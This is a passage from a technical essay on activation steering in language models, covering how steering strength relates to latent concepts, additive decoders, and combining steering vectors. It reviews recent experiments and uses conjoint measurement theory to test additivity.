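With linear identification, by contrast, equal increases in strength produce equal changes, but a single vector can change several concepts. In the earlier example, where c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂, raising c₁ by 1 while holding c₂ fixed raises both z₁ and z₂ by one half, from any starting point. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows more generally that if a method identifies concept changes only up to a linear map, the vector it learns for one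 concept can change every other concept too. Separating the concepts then requires, for every concept, pairs of examples that differ only in that concept. Identification up to permutation and scaling avoids both uneven changes and mixed concepts, since each vector changes one concept by a constant, though unknown, amount per unit of strength.

### Claims about strength that survive

From any one starting point, a larger α always gives a larger z', or always a smaller one if φ is decreasing. As before, if z ranges over an interval, one labelled comparison determines the direction for every starting point.

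Adding 1 to the code twice brings z to the same place as adding 2 once, whatever φ is. However, the second addition may change z much more or much less than the first.

A researcher can also set the code to a value observed in data instead of adding to it. If a photograph of a ball at height 0.8 has the code 0.512, then setting another photograph's code to 0.512 puts its ball at height 0.8. This works for every invertible φ because equal codes correspond to equal heights. It also works for concepts without a measured scale, so a researcher can make a text as formal as a particular letter without having a numerical measure of formality.

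Percentiles work the same way. Setting the code to its 90th percentile puts the latent variable at its 90th percentile if φ is increasing, and at its 10th if φ is decreasing. Setting the code to its mean, however, need not put the latent variable at its mean, as in the earlier example of the cube.

All of these claims hold only if the new code stays within the range of φ. Outside that range, φ⁻¹ is undefined and the theorem gives no guarantee. Setting a code to an observed value keeps that coordinate in range, although its combination with the other coordinates may never occur in the data.

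### Birth years and populations

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran an early test of whether steering preserves order. For each of six numeric properties, including birth year, population and elevation, they asked a language model about 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded its answer and its activation at the name. They used partial least squares, with the model's answers as labels, to find directions in the activations. In Llama 2-13B, seven such directions predicted the model's answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91. Elevation was the hardest property to predict, with an R² of 0.43.

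They then tested each direction causally by shifting the activations along it in 80 steps, for 100 people or places held out from the fitting, and recording the new answers. They scored each direction with Spearman's rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the number in the answer. Rank correlation suits elementwise identification well because it uses only order. In Llama 2-13B, the average correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

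Two of their examples show how such scores arise. One edits the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, and the other edits the population of the German town of Zittau. A strength of 0 means no edit.

| Strength | Popper's birth year | Zittau's population |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
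| 0.4 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.8 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The values in both columns follow the order of the steering strengths, with rank correlations of 0.98, but the steps are very uneven. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.1 leaves Popper's birth year unchanged, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 44 years. For Zittau, the first step multiplies the population by 250, and raising the strength beyond 0.5 has no further effect. The population steps are still uneven on a log scale.

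The Popper column comes from the best of six directions. The direction that best predicted birth years broke the order, giving 1883 at a strength of −0.3, 1619 from −0.4 to −0.7, and 1888 at −0.8. So a direction that works well as a probe doesn't necessarily work well for steering, and even order needs checking for each direction.

Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and partly from numbers that are common in its training data, such as the populations of China and of the world. They also conclude that the activation space is "not linear in this direction". The answers alone don't show this, because a model can produce the same kind of jump even when every internal step is linear.

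### A curved response without a curved coordinate map

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a model simple enough to show where such curves come from. They divide the vocabulary into separate concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context that shares its concept. The model gives each context a freely chosen vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the *logits*, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that training has fitted the probabilities in the data perfectly.

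Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the average h in contexts that show the concept minus the average h in contrasting contexts. The logits become Wh + αWv, so each logit is linear in α. If training is perfect, a token's slope is M plus a constant shared by all tokens, where M is the token's average log-probability in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second. Steering therefore multiplies each token's original probability by e^(αM), and the softmax rescales the results to sum to 1.

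A token's probability rises only while its M is above the probability-weighted average of M. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M, so the average rises and passes the M of one token after another. The probability of most tokens therefore rises and then falls. It always rises for the tokens with the highest M and always falls for those with the lowest.

For example, suppose three tokens have M equal to 0, 1 and 2, and starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The second and third belong to the target concept.

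| α | Token with M = 0 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 2 | Target concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 57% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 97% |

The middle token's probability peaks at α = 2.25 and then declines, while the probability of the whole concept follows an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the target concept's probability always rises along this kind of curve. The position of the peak depends on the prompt. If the starting probabilities are 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%, the middle token peaks at α = 3.45.

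The example also shows how the steered answer for Zittau's population could jump. Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer. It outputs the first token until α = 2.25 and the third token after that, but never the middle one, even though every logit changes linearly with α. If the three tokens stood for a small, a medium and a huge population, the answer would go straight from small to huge.

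Real transformers add another source of curvature by normalising activations, which means rescaling them to a standard size before later steps use them. If h and v are at right angles and both have length 1, the component of the normalised vector along v is α/√(1 + α²). This is 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95 for α = 1, 2 and 3, so each further unit of strength has less effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at very large strengths the logits approach a limit that depends on v but not on the prompt.

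They tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with about nine million parameters to models with eight billion, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and lying. The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared consistently. The S-shaped curve for concepts was less reliable, and they describe that prediction as more often true than false. It held less often when they steered early layers, and for harder concepts such as lying.

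The measurement can also change the curve's shape. A second language model judged whether each steered text expressed the concept. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose early, dipped and rose again, because the judge had counted merely sad or cold words as evil. Stricter instructions for the judge removed most of the early rise.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a different pattern. As strength increased from 1 to 20, the expression of a trait rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while the coherence and relevance of the answers dropped throughout. The judges may partly explain the difference between the two findings, since the judge in the eleven-model tests accepted any related word, even in nonsense. A falling trait score at high strength doesn't show that φ has changed direction, because the score no longer measures the latent variable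 alone once the text breaks down.

### Telling the softmax from the coordinate map

Suppose a model chooses between a formal and a casual greeting, and the probability of the formal one follows a perfect S-curve as the steering strength α increases. Two explanations could account for this curve.

In the first case, the text's formality is u, steering adds α to it, and formality equals the log-odds of the formal greeting (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the casual greeting's). The coordinate map is the identity, and all the curvature comes from the softmax. In the second case, the text's formality is z = e^u, the code is log z, steering multiplies formality by e^α, and formality equals the odds of the formal greeting instead of the log-odds.

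Both explanations give a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(u+α)) at every strength and for every text. They differ on whether equal increases in strength add equal amounts of formality, and we cannot settle that from any record of greetings. More generally, an experimenter sees only the combined effect of two functions, one from the code to the latent variable and one from the latent variable to behaviour. If we change the first, we can always change the second to compensate.

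We can undo the softmax because it is a known function. When there are two possible answers, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averages this difference over test questions at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, fits a straight line, and takes the slope as the vector's steerability. The slope is a good summary if the points lie close to a line, but even a perfect line would show only that the log-odds are linear in α, which both greeting explanations predict. The paper also reports the share of questions on which steering lowers the logit difference. This share depends only on the direction of each change, so it stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scale.

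A report from the interpretability company Goodfire AI and its academic collaborators draws a stronger conclusion from steering strength. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements typical of, for example, a narcissist. They varied both the steering strength and the number N of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, and fitted

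log-odds = aα + b + γNᵏ,

where a, b, γ and k are constants. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, on average over five personas. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that steering changes how strongly the model believes in a concept before it sees any evidence, while examples supply the evidence.

The close fit supports the claim that, over the range tested, each unit of strength adds about the same amount to the average log-odds, however many examples the prompt contains. But that range was limited to strengths between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, and the pattern broke down at larger strengths. The fit also used averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that a given strength has the same effect on each question.

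Treating log-odds as a measure of belief is a choice of scale. Bigelow and colleagues assume that concepts are linear directions in the activations, and they equate the model's belief in a persona with the probability of an answer that fits it. Under this definition, log-odds are the natural scale for belief. If we instead measured the persona's strength by the odds, each dose would multiply that strength in the same data.

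Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the scale. Bigelow and colleagues warn that behaviour can shift dramatically after a small change in strength. Suppose each unit of α adds 2 to log-odds that start at −4. The probability rises from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%. These four steps are equal in log-odds, but the second and third each add 38 percentage points to the probability, while the first and fourth each add only 10. The warning is still useful because a person who deploys the model cares about the probability that it behaves badly.

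The most direct evidence on whether a steering vector can be used at the same strength on every prompt comes from *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), which measured dose-response curves for the same vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent set-up with tools and format instructions. The strength that produced half of the full effect fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting for Qwen2.5-7B, and rose from 4.8 to 5.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama shift is less certain because it loses statistical significance under a stricter rule about which doses to include. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change.

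Comparing effects at a single strength would have been misleading. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent setting was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another. Pinto's results are strong evidence against reusing one setting's strength in another, but they aren't evidence that φ is curved, because even with an affine φ, a prompt that starts with lower log-odds needs a greater strength to reach 50%.

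### Whether behaviour identifies the vector

So far we have taken v as given and asked what α means. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour doesn't determine v either. Near a given activation, a small steering step changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Adding to v any vector v₀ in the *null space* of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0, leaves αJv unchanged, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. For instance, if Jv depends only on the first two of v's three coordinates, then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) have the same first-order effect.

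The algebra is correct, but it requires J's null space to contain more than the zero vector. A typical model has about 50,000 logits and 4,000 activation coordinates, so every direction could in principle affect the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J's effective rank is much lower than 4,000, but they count only directions whose effect exceeds a small fraction of the largest. A direction below that cutoff has a weak effect, which a large enough α can make visible. A vector that has no effect on any prompt must also lie in J's null space for every prompt.

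They also argue that one can transform the activations by an invertible matrix and change the next layer's weights to compensate. But this changes the network, so it doesn't give two equivalent vectors for a network with fixed weights.

Their main experiment steered Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B towards formality, politeness and humour. They compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector orthogonal to it, and scored the texts with simple rules based on word choice and style. The average difference was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, both below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. They take this as confirmation that many different vectors are equivalent.

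That inference depends on how long the added vector is compared with v. The random vectors have length 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of v. Adding a unit vector at right angles turns v by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10, so similar behaviour would be expected, but it turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, and similar behaviour would then be much more surprising. They describe the method as requiring a combined vector about as long as v. Adding a vector at right angles always increases the length, so without rescaling, the added vector must be short compared with v.

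Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the random vectors alone, without v, and report 96% to 102% of the effect of v. If the null-space argument were right, the random vectors should have had no effect by themselves. The most natural explanation is that neither v nor the random vectors changed the scores much, so both sets of texts scored about the same as unsteered text would have. The results table has no unsteered baseline to rule this out.

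Their criterion for equivalence also required a high correlation between the scores under the two vectors, but the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.41. Noise in the sampled texts could explain the low correlations, but they aren't positive evidence of equivalence. They also accept that a random orthogonal vector lies only partly in the null space. They write that the part outside the null space may change the logits about as much as v does, but in no consistent direction, so the trait scores stay nearly the same. That would explain similar scores, but under the equivalence that the null-space argument describes, the logits themselves stay the same.

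A better test would estimate the null space directly, pick a vector from it with the same length as v, and compare four conditions: no steering, v alone, the null-space vector alone, and both together. If the null-space argument is right, adding the null-space vector will have no effect, with or without v, while adding v will have an effect in both cases.

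## Adding features together

Adding features can mean adding amounts of one latent variable, such as combining a rise of one metre with a rise of two metres to get three. It can also mean changing different latent variables at once, such as making a reply both short and in German. Elementwise identification supports adding amounts only if the coordinate map φ is affine. It supports changing separate code coordinates together even if φ is not affine, but steering vectors act on activations, where combined changes need a further assumption about the decoder.

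### Adding amounts of one latent variable

Suppose again that c = z³, but z is now a height in metres and can exceed 1. Heights of 1 and 2 metres have codes 1 and 8. These codes add up to 9, which is the code for a height of about 2.08 metres rather than the combined height of 3 metres.

Perhaps a looser rule of addition survives the curve. Suppose we stop asking that the codes of a and b add up to the code of a + b. We only ask for two functions ψ and χ, of any shape, that turn the two amounts into numbers whose sum is the code of the total:

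φ(a + b) = ψ(a) + χ(b) for all a and b.

Mathematicians call this Pexider's equation, and only an affine φ satisfies it if φ is continuous. To see why, set b = 0, which gives ψ(a) = φ(a) − χ(0), and then a = 0, which gives χ(b) = φ(b) − ψ(0). Since ψ(0) + χ(0) = φ(0), the equation becomes

φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b) − φ(0).

Let g(x) = φ(x) − φ(0). Then g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b), which is Cauchy's equation. Applying it repeatedly gives g(nx) = n g(x) for every whole number n, so g(1/n) = g(1)/n and g(m/n) = (m/n) g(1). Thus g(x) = g(1)x at every fraction and, by continuity, everywhere else, so φ(x) = φ(0) + g(1)x. The same steps work when z ranges only from 0 to 1, as long as a, b and a + b are all in that range.

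The same argument applies to each number in an activation. If the activation for a + b is always the sum of one vector that depends on a and another that depends on b, the layer must store the variable along a straight line, with equally spaced values at equally spaced points.

Adding codes combines a and b into φ⁻¹(φ(a) + φ(b)), which is ∛(a³ + b³) when φ is the cube and ab when φ is the logarithm. Like ordinary addition, both operations give the same result in any order and any grouping, so checking for this consistency won't reveal a curved φ.

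### Difference vectors

Researchers sometimes complete analogies by subtracting one activation from another and adding the difference to a third. If the code is the cube of the latent variable, the step from 1 to 2 metres changes the code by 8 − 1 = 7, while the step from 5 to 6 metres changes it by 216 − 125 = 91. Adding 7 to the code of 5 metres gives 132, which is the code of about 5.09 metres, so the method fails to complete the analogy "1 is to 2 as 5 is to 6".

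An analogy still holds if the variable has the same starting value in both steps and the same final value in both, while something else differs. Suppose one ball rises from 1 to 2, first with a second ball low in the picture and then with it high. The code difference is (7, 0) in both cases, and the two differences would also be equal under any other φ. If a concept has only two values, all steps in the same direction have the same start and end. Word pairs that differ in such a concept can therefore have parallel difference vectors even if φ isn't affine.

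### Combining changes to different latent variables

Suppose we add α to c₁ and β to c₂. Under elementwise identification, the new value of z₁ is φ₁⁻¹(φ₁(z₁) + α), which doesn't depend on z₂ or β. Likewise, the new value of z₂ doesn't depend on z₁ or α. Making both changes, in either order, therefore moves each variable as far as its own change would alone. This claim is invariant because it holds for every φ₁ and φ₂, although we still don't know how far either variable moves.

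The claim can fail for activations. Suppose h = (1, 0) in the layer that stores c₁ as the length of h and c₂ as its angle. Doubling the length changes h by (1, 0), and turning h to 90° instead changes it by (−1, 1). Adding both changes to h gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and angle 45°, but the activation with length 2 and angle 90° is (0, 2).

Changes to the activation add up in this way if and only if the decoder has the form h(c₁, c₂) = h₁(c₁) + h₂(c₂). If it does, raising c₁ changes only h₁, by an amount that doesn't depend on c₂. Conversely, if the changes always add up, then for any reference point (r₁, r₂), the activation at (c₁, c₂) is h(c₁, r₂) + h(r₁, c₂) − h(r₁, r₂), which is a function of c₁ plus a function of c₂.

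Even such a decoder doesn't guarantee one fixed vector per variable. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with four outputs:

f(z) = (z₁, z₁², z₁³, z₁⁴) + (z₂ + 1, (z₂ + 1)², (z₂ + 1)³, (z₂ + 1)⁴).

Raising z₁ from −1 to −0.5 changes the output by (0.5, −0.75, 0.875, −0.94), whatever z₂ is. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 changes the output by (0.5, −0.25, 0.125, −0.06). A researcher could reuse either change at other values of z₂, but not at other starting values of z₁.

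### What an additive decoder identifies

Lachapelle and colleagues call a decoder *additive* if it splits the latent variables into separate groups and its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one group:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₙ(zₙ).

Here each group holds a single variable, but it could hold more, such as both coordinates of a ball. The picture of a scene is then the sum of the pictures of its objects. A multiplicative decoder also fits, because taking logarithms of the data turns the product into a sum. So does a decoder that applies any other known invertible function to the sum.

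Their theorem shows that additivity can make latent variables identifiable without the auxiliary variables that other theorems use. The latent variables may depend on one another, and the learner has only images. It fits an additive decoder g(c) = g₁(c₁) + … + gₙ(cₙ), which must reproduce every training image exactly.

The proof compares second derivatives. Write z = v(c) for the unknown map from the code to the latent variables, so that f(v(c)) = g(c). Differentiate both sides with respect to two different code coordinates, c_j and c_k. The right-hand side gives zero, because no term of g contains both. The left-hand side gives

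Σᵢ [ fᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂c_j)(∂vᵢ/∂c_k) + fᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂c_j∂c_k ] = 0.

Each fᵢ′ and fᵢ″ is a vector with one entry per pixel value. The theorem assumes *sufficient nonlinearity*, meaning that these 2n vectors are linearly independent at every point. A weighted sum of linearly independent vectors is zero only if every coefficient is zero, so (∂vᵢ/∂c_j)(∂vᵢ/∂c_k) = 0 for every i. At any one point, each latent variable therefore has a nonzero derivative with respect to at most one code coordinate, and because v is invertible, exactly one.

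The pairing can differ between disconnected parts of the space, as in the earlier example of two squares. If the space is path-connected, the pairing is the same everywhere, because the derivatives would have to jump for it to change. If each fᵢ and each gᵢ is also invertible on its own, the latent variables are identified elementwise (or blockwise, for larger groups).

Linear decoders fail the nonlinearity condition because their second derivatives are zero. Any invertible matrix can then mix the latent variables, and the decoder that undoes the mixing is still linear and therefore additive. Additivity therefore doesn't help separate the variables, even though a fixed vector for each variable works perfectly with a linear decoder. *Sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, have linear decoders, so any argument that their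 features are the true latent variables must rely on sparsity or some other assumption.

### The contribution is fixed, but not the variable behind it

Under the full set of assumptions, the theorem also links each part of the learned decoder to a part of the true one. With the code coordinate c_j matched to the latent variable z_π(j),

g_j(c_j) = f_π(j)(z_π(j)) + k_j,

where the k_j are constant vectors that add up to zero. In pictures, the learned part for one ball draws that ball correctly, except that it may add a constant image, such as a grey background, which the other parts subtract.

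The constants cancel when we compare two positions of the same ball, so the training data determine exactly how much moving the ball from one position to the other changes each pixel. The data still don't determine which number represents each position, since a change in f₁ can compensate for replacing z₁ by z₁³.

A claim about contributions can therefore be independent of φ₁ and φ₂ even when a similar claim about the variables is not. For example, whether ball 1's move changed the picture more than ball 2's, measured by the summed squared difference in pixel values, does not depend on φ₁ and φ₂, although whether ball 1 moved further than ball 2 does.

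### Combinations that never occurred in training

An additive decoder can also produce correct images for new combinations. Suppose each ball is sometimes in the upper half of the picture during training, but the two are never there together. We then set the code to put the first ball at height 0.8 and the second at 0.9. Each ball was at its height at some point in training, so each part of the learned decoder is correct up to a constant, and the constants cancel in the sum. Lachapelle and colleagues prove this for every combination of values that occurred separately, and call it *Cartesian-product extrapolation*.

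Elementwise identification alone doesn't guarantee this. A non-additive decoder could match the true one on all the training images and still produce arbitrary images in the missing quarter.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on images of 64 by 64 pixels. One dataset had the gap just described, with 20,000 training images in which only the balls' heights varied. For the second, they let the balls move both horizontally and vertically and removed images in which one ball hid the other. They made one version of this dataset with independent positions and one with dependent positions. The scores below measure how well the learned code matches the true positions. They range from 0 to 100 and are averaged over ten training runs. The score is a rank correlation for the first dataset and the R² of a regression tree for the second.

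| Data | Additive decoder | Unrestricted decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only, combinations seen in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Heights only, both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Both directions, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Both directions, dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of decoder reproduced the training images with very small errors, so reconstruction error alone wouldn't have shown which code was better. The additive decoder also generated plausible images of both balls in the upper half, but the unrestricted decoder did not.

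Additive decoders can't model one object hiding another. If ball B moves in front of ball A, some of A's pixels disappear although A hasn't moved, and a term that depends only on A's position can't produce that change. Some new combinations are also physically impossible. If two balls on a line occur at positions (1, 2) and (2, 1), the theorem also covers (1, 1), where both would occupy the same place.

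Later work relaxes the assumption that the decoder is additive. An overview, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), writes the decoder as a weighted sum of parts, with weights that may depend on all the latent variables. That form can describe one part hiding another, but it isn't additive in the sense above, so the theorem doesn't cover it. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) calls additive deterministic decoders quite restrictive. It instead assumes that an energy function, which determines an input's probability, is a sum of separate terms for each factor, and uses this to classify inputs with unseen combinations of factors.

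### Combining steering vectors in language models

When a researcher adds two steering vectors to a language model, either vector may shift both latent variables, and later layers may respond to the sum in ways they don't to either vector alone. Experiments from 2026 show both problems, although some pairs of vectors combine well.

Overlap between the vectors is the simpler problem. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the cosines between vectors for different tones at one layer and found −0.45 for concise and expert, and 0.46 for casual and empathetic. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.45 partly cancel, so their sum has a component of only 0.55 along each. With a cosine of 0.46, that component is 1.46. If the cosine is −0.45 and the second vector has length 3 instead of 1, the sum has a negative component along the first (1 − 1.35 = −0.35), so it points away from the first vector.

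Orthogonal feature vectors don't have this overlap, but their effects can still depend on each other. In the polar layer at h = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and adding (1, 0) changes only the activation's length. Adding (0, 1) alone turns the activation to 45°, but adding both vectors turns it only to about 27°.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) report the most discouraging results in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built 36 vectors for traits of writing style, such as formal tone, rhyme or emoji use, and combined up to four at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Another language model scored each trait and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. For pairs of vectors, the table shows the average change in a trait's score compared with using that trait's vector alone.

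| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

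These are tests of interference, because they compare the same trait with and without a second vector.

Some of the losses probably reflect smaller doses. Averaging two tuned vectors halves the strength of each. In the equal-length methods, each vector in a pair has the length of an average unscaled vector at that layer, whereas Subbiah and colleagues had searched multiples from 1 to 5 for single vectors. Using four vectors halves each one's share again, which may be why coherence rose as they added more. Adding the vectors at different layers keeps each at its tuned strength, but the text often broke down. These results show that strengths tuned separately can fail when combined, but not how much of the loss comes from one concept disturbing another.

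Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, reached a more favourable conclusion with plain addition. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and applied each vector at the layer and strength that had worked best for it alone. Language worked best in earlier layers and conciseness in middle ones. Pairs such as German and conciseness then took effect together, and combinations of three attributes partly worked. The vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, and combinations became less reliable where the cosine between vectors rose, as it did for language and conciseness in later layers.

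Separate layers can't be the whole explanation, since Subbiah and colleagues also tried them. But they considered only layers 16 and 20, and when both traits had the same best layer, they moved one vector by a single layer. They also paired two writing styles, whereas a reply's language and length are very different properties. Kang and colleagues counted a combination as successful if both attributes appeared in relevant text, so their results don't show that each effect kept its size.

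### Do the effects on behaviour add up?

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures additivity by removing subsets of the 16 most active sparse-autoencoder features on each prompt. Ma, Mei and Sala tried 384 subsets per prompt and recorded a number for the model's behaviour each time. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each feature one fixed effect and adds the effects. Their *additivity residual* is the share of the variance in behaviour that the best such fit leaves unexplained. It is zero if the behaviour is an affine function of the activation over the subsets tested.

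The residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but was often small. In the main comparison, the additive model's predictions on new subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured behaviour. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996.

They also rotated the 16 contributions, which mixes the features but keeps their total and the space they span. The original features had the lower residual in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.02 for the original features and 0.12 for the rotated ones. Both would have been zero if the later layers were affine, so the gap shows that those layers are not affine and that this affects the learned features less than mixtures of them. Halving the size of the removals lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected if the later layers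 are close to affine over short distances.

Adding new directions was much less predictable than removing features that were already active. Ma and colleagues switched 16 published steering directions on and off in 1,024 combinations in Llama 3.1-8B and measured the response on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained and had a rank correlation of 0.59. Including pairwise terms reduced the unexplained variance to 39% and raised the rank correlation to 0.78.

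These residuals depend on the scale used to measure the behaviour. They stay the same when the behaviour is multiplied by a constant or shifted, as Ma and colleagues point out, but a nonlinear change of scale can create or remove an interaction. In the earlier example, steps of 2 in log-odds, starting from −4, raised a probability from 2% to 12% and then 50%. If two features supply one step each, they do not interact on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the pair adds 28 percentage points more than the two separate effects combined, and an additive model would leave 14% of the variance unexplained.

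Start from log-odds of 0 instead, and the probabilities are 50%, 88% and 98%. Now the pair falls 28 points short of the sum. The general rule appears in a paper about human judgement, *Two base rates, two weights* (2026). If an observed score is a curved function h of an additive quantity η, and two influences add u and v to η, the apparent interaction is

h(η + u + v) − h(η + u) − h(η + v) + h(η) = ∫₀ᵘ ∫₀ᵛ h″(η + r + t) dt dr.

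An S-shaped h bends upwards below its midpoint and downwards above it. Two positive influences therefore seem to reinforce each other in the lower half and weaken each other in the upper half. If one influence is positive and the other negative, the sign of this apparent interaction is reversed in both halves.

When two features together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, the shortfall is hard to interpret without knowing how the measure is scaled. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two cues in one prompt shifted behaviour by only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate shifts. The cues may interfere inside the model, or the measure may flatten out near its upper end.

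### Additivity when we know only the order

Changing the scale removes some interactions but not others, and we can use the order of the outcomes to tell which. *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey, 1964) develops the theory for two factors that jointly affect one outcome, when an observer can rank the outcomes but can't assign meaningful numbers to them or to the factors.

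Suppose we steer a model towards formality using one vector at strength α and another at strength β, and record how often the model produces a formal greeting.

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| α = 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| α = 2 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

This argument treats equal percentages as exact ties and otherwise uses only their order. The outcome at (1, 0) ties with the outcome at (0, 1), so the first step in α has the same effect as the first step in β. The outcome at (2, 0) ties with the outcome at (1, 1), so once α is at 1, raising it to 2 also has the same effect as raising β from 0 to 1. The two steps in α therefore have equal effects. The same reasoning shows that the steps in β have equal effects.

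For each vector, we can now assign contributions of 0, 1 and 2 to the strengths 0, 1 and 2, and all the outcomes in the table follow the order of the summed contributions. We would have found the same contributions with letter grades instead of percentages, because we never used the size of a percentage.

Not every table allows this. If contributions f(α) and g(β) exist whose sums reproduce the order, the table must meet a condition called *double cancellation*. For any three strengths a, b and c of one vector and x, y and z of the other, it requires that

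if (a, y) ≥ (b, x) and (b, z) ≥ (c, y), then (a, z) ≥ (c, x),

where ≥ compares outcomes. The reason is simple arithmetic. Adding the inequalities f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y), and cancelling f(b) and g(y) from both sides, leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x).

This table breaks the condition:

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| α = 1 | 15% | 45% | 70% |
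| α = 2 | 50% | 60% | 90% |

The outcome is greater at (0, 1) than at (1, 0), and greater at (1, 2) than at (2, 1). Double cancellation then requires the outcome at (0, 2) to be at least as great as the one at (2, 0), but the values are 40% and 50%. The percentages rise along every row and column, but no increasing transformation can make each one the sum of a row term and a column term. This interaction therefore remains under any increasing rescaling of the outcome, unlike the extra 28 percentage points.

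Luce and Tukey's theorem is the converse, and it needs two more conditions. *Solvability* means that for any outcome and any strength of one vector, some strength of the other produces that outcome. The *Archimedean condition* means that no difference is infinitely large compared with another, so enough equal steps eventually exceed any given level. If the order satisfies these conditions and double cancellation, contributions f and g exist. They are unique except that we may multiply both by the same positive number and shift each by its own constant. Both factors therefore have interval scales, with a common unit because the multiplier is shared.

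Uniqueness depends on having enough levels or exact ties. With two strengths of each vector and the order (0, 0) < (1, 0) < (0, 1) < (1, 1), the vectors could contribute 1 and 2 at strength 1, or 1 and 100. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* treats the question of when a finite table has only one solution as a separate problem.

Under the theorem, the choice between representing joint effects as sums or as products is also a convention, as Luce and Narens (1983) explain. Physics usually uses products, but taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and preserves the order. For example, ordering rectangles by area satisfies double cancellation, although area is width times height. So a table that passes the test shows that some scale makes the contributions add, but not that the concept itself is additive rather than multiplicative. The two accounts of the formal greeting in the discussion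 of steering strength differ in this way.

### The same test with two steering vectors

A researcher could run this test on a real model using a single outcome that both vectors affect, such as the share of formal greetings. Scoring a reply's language and length separately would not work, because the test compares joint effects on one ordering.

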